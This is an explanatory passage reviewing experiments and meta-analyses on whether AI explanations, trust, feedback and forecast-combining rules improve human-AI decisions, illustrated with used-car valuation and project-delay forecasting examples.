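In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues examined how trust and a sense of responsibility relate to following wrong advice. They asked 200 people recruited online whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their first answer after seeing the AI's, and about half also saw a SHAP explanation. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and never told participants which answers were right.

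Over the 12 cases, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 0.6 times. Those who saw explanations rated the system as more transparent. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and assigned it more responsibility for the outcome. Both attitudes were associated with more switches from right to wrong, but neither was significantly associated with switches from wrong to right. Among people with similar trust in the system and similar views of its responsibility, however, those who found it more transparent switched from right to wrong less often.

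Wagan and Sidra's model also runs from explanations through trust to decisions, but it ends in better decisions. This contrast shows why it matters to measure the decisions themselves. The AI in the car experiment was right half the time on a two-way question, which is no better than chance. Nobody should trust such an AI, so the contrast doesn't show that trust is generally harmful. The experiment also gave participants more chances to be misled than to be corrected. Someone whose first answers were right for eight of the 12 cars would have about four chances to give up a right answer and only two to correct a wrong one.

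The evidence that explanations themselves caused harm is weak. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random, but not the levels of trust or responsibility, so people who trusted the system more may have differed in other ways. The direct comparison between the two groups implies about 0.3 more harmful switches per person with explanations, a difference that chance could easily produce with 200 participants.

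### What explanations add on average

A single experiment can give an unusual result, so researchers pool many of them in a meta-analysis, which gives more weight to more precise results. Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. The comparison between AI plus explanations and no support covered about 4,600 participants, and the comparison between AI plus explanations and AI alone covered about 7,700.

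Because the studies used different tasks, Haag expressed each effect in standard deviations, dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. For example, if people without support averaged 70 correct decisions out of 100, with a standard deviation of ten, an effect of 0.52 would mean about five more correct decisions. The last column of the table uses this hypothetical standard deviation.

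| Comparison | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval | Extra correct decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations vs no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 5.2 |
| AI with explanations vs AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 0.9 |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 | 0.5 |
| Feature attributions vs AI alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 | 1.1 |
| Similar examples vs AI alone | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 | 0.7 |
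| Counterfactuals vs AI alone | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 | −0.2 |

If scores follow a bell curve, these figures mean that the average person with AI and explanations would outperform about 70% of people with no support, but only about 54% of people who had the AI alone. A vendor who quoted the 0.52 as the benefit of explanations would overstate it, because that figure includes the benefit of the AI's predictions.

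Risk of bias refers to features of a study that could distort its result, such as an unclear method of assigning people to groups or the removal of many participants afterwards. The added effect of explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk. The last figure was not statistically significant. It makes a large average gain from explanations unlikely, but it doesn't prove that they add nothing.

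Feature attributions were the only explanation type with a significant effect of their own. Chance could easily explain the differences between the three types, so this doesn't show that attributions work better than the others. The estimate for attributions is also more precise than the other two, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

These results cover only classification tasks, in which people choose among set options and each answer is right or wrong. Deciding whether a project will be late is classification, but estimating how late it will be isn't. If an explanation led a manager to raise an estimate from 20 days to 35 when the true delay was 40, the improvement could be valuable, but Haag would have excluded a study of such estimates. Haag also excluded experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, to help them learn for the next one.

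An average near zero can include some large effects. In the comparison with AI alone, most of the variation between studies came from five unusual results. The factory heatmaps show how much an explanation can help when workers can check it. Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type, but the meta-analysis didn't measure that fit.

### When people make the AI less accurate

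Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Unlike Haag's comparisons, these experiments can show whether people with AI outperform the AI by itself.

On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, an effect called augmentation. There was no average synergy, because the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Neither the AI's explanations nor its displayed confidence made a significant difference.

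The combination of people and AI beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that shows both patterns. The tasks shared the same design, and the AI was right 73% of the time in each. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still less than the AI alone.

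The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision, so poor judgement about when to override the AI would directly reduce accuracy.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI models have become far more capable since. If the pattern still holds, every task on which AI has overtaken people has moved from the group with gains to the group with losses. Managers would still do better on those tasks with AI than without it, but if they had the final say, the results would be worse than the AI's alone. The calculation with a hundred decisions supports the same conclusion.

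This is an extrapolation from differences between tasks, and the meta-analysis can't show whether it holds for newer models. People might defer more to a system that is obviously better than they are, which would bring their combined accuracy closer to the AI's but also let more of its remaining errors through. A manager who has information the model lacks may also decide better than an excellent model, as with the closed road in Finland.

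A firm therefore has to measure whether its experts or its models do better on each task. At Quebec's transport ministry, for example, letting experts adjust the models' forecasts would be most promising for organising the site, the only task on which the experts did better.

When making decisions, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27, but when creating content such as text or images, they did better by 0.19. That gain was not statistically significant, although the difference between the two kinds of task was. Drafting a project plan with AI may therefore work better than approving its forecasts. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend assigning separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, but only three of the experiments had tried this, too few to show a reliable gain.

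### Feedback and learning

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that these experiments gave people little chance to improve. They examined all 74 papers in the meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, people made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice or being told which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included feedback on results.

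With feedback, humans and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.12 standard deviations. Without feedback, they did worse by 0.17, though the evidence for a difference between the two conditions was only tentative. The gap was larger in experiments with explanations, where feedback was associated with a gain of 0.30 and its absence with a loss of 0.31.

A plausible reason is that managers can't tell from an explanation alone whether the model gives a factor such as long lags too much weight. After seeing the results of 20 projects where the model predicted a delay because of long lags, a manager might notice that these forecasts are usually right for roads and usually wrong for hospitals. The explanation would then help the manager recognise which forecasts to doubt.

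The comparison can't show that feedback caused the improvement, because none of the papers varied feedback within an experiment. The papers that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. The 0.30 figure also comes from 24 results in only a few papers, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Ahn and colleagues did assign feedback and explanations at random in their speed-dating experiments, and neither improved accuracy much.

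Berger and colleagues also point out that feedback helps less when it is delayed or noisy, or when people can't see the features that predict the result. Project managers face all these difficulties, but a firm could partly solve them by training managers on finished projects. A manager would read each project's original plan, write down a forecast, see the AI's forecast and explanation, and then immediately learn how the project ended. Thirty projects might take two days. To test whether the training worked, the firm could tell half of the managers how the projects ended and withhold this from the rest until both groups had forecast a further set.

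### No safe rule for combining two forecasts

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no rule such as averaging the manager's forecast and the AI's is safe in every situation, so a firm can't rely on one to avoid the need for learning.

Their theorem assumes that both forecasters are calibrated. If a calibrated manager gives many projects an 80% chance of delay, 80% of them will be late. A fixed rule turns each pair of probabilities, the manager's *m* and the AI's *a*, into a verdict of "late" or "on time". Under the theorem, any rule guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the less accurate forecaster must follow the same forecaster every time. The only important exception is when one forecaster gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

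For example, a hypothetical firm has built 100 roads and 100 hospitals, and the manager and the AI gave the same mix of forecasts for the roads as for the hospitals.

| Manager's chance of delay | AI's chance of delay | Projects of each type | Late roads | Late hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 | 10 |

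Both forecasters are calibrated for each type of project. For example, the manager gave 50 roads an 80% chance of delay, and 40 of them were late. If each forecaster predicts "late" whenever they put the chance of delay above 50%, each is correct on 70 roads and 70 hospitals.

When the two disagree, the average of their forecasts is 60%, so the averaging rule predicts "late". This prediction is right for all 20 hospitals on which they disagree and wrong for all 20 roads. The rule gets 80 hospitals right, which is synergy, but only 60 roads, which is worse than either forecaster alone. Following whoever is more confident gives the same results. Predicting "on time" after every disagreement would get 80 roads and 60 hospitals right.

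The forecasts are identical for roads and hospitals, so the firm can't use them to decide which rule to apply. The proof extends this argument to any rule that sometimes departs from each forecaster. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg construct cases in which those departures are mistakes, then add others that keep both forecasters calibrated. Across the combined cases, the rule does worse than both forecasters.

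The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't imply that combining forecasts usually fails. It also applies to yes-or-no verdicts. If the firm instead needs a probability, for instance to set a reserve, and measures squared error, averaging the forecasts never does worse than the worse forecaster. For the roads, the average squared error is 0.192 with averaged forecasts and 0.200 with either forecaster alone. Explanations could also help, because a manager who knows why the AI gave 40% has more information than the two probabilities used by the theorem's rules.

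To choose a good rule, the firm needs records of what happened when the manager and the AI disagreed. It can get them only if managers write down their own forecasts before seeing the AI's. That is a reason to use the procedure even if it doesn't immediately improve decisions. But a firm that finishes 20 projects a year and has a disagreement on one in five will need five years to record 20 of them.

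In the meantime, Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the main responsibility and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. A firm whose AI forecasts better than its managers could follow the AI unless a manager is certain that it is wrong, as the Finnish manager was about the closed road. A calibrated manager who is 95% sure may still be wrong in most of the cases where the AI disagrees, so high confidence alone isn't enough to justify an override. The firm should ask what fact makes the manager certain, and check later whether that fact was true.
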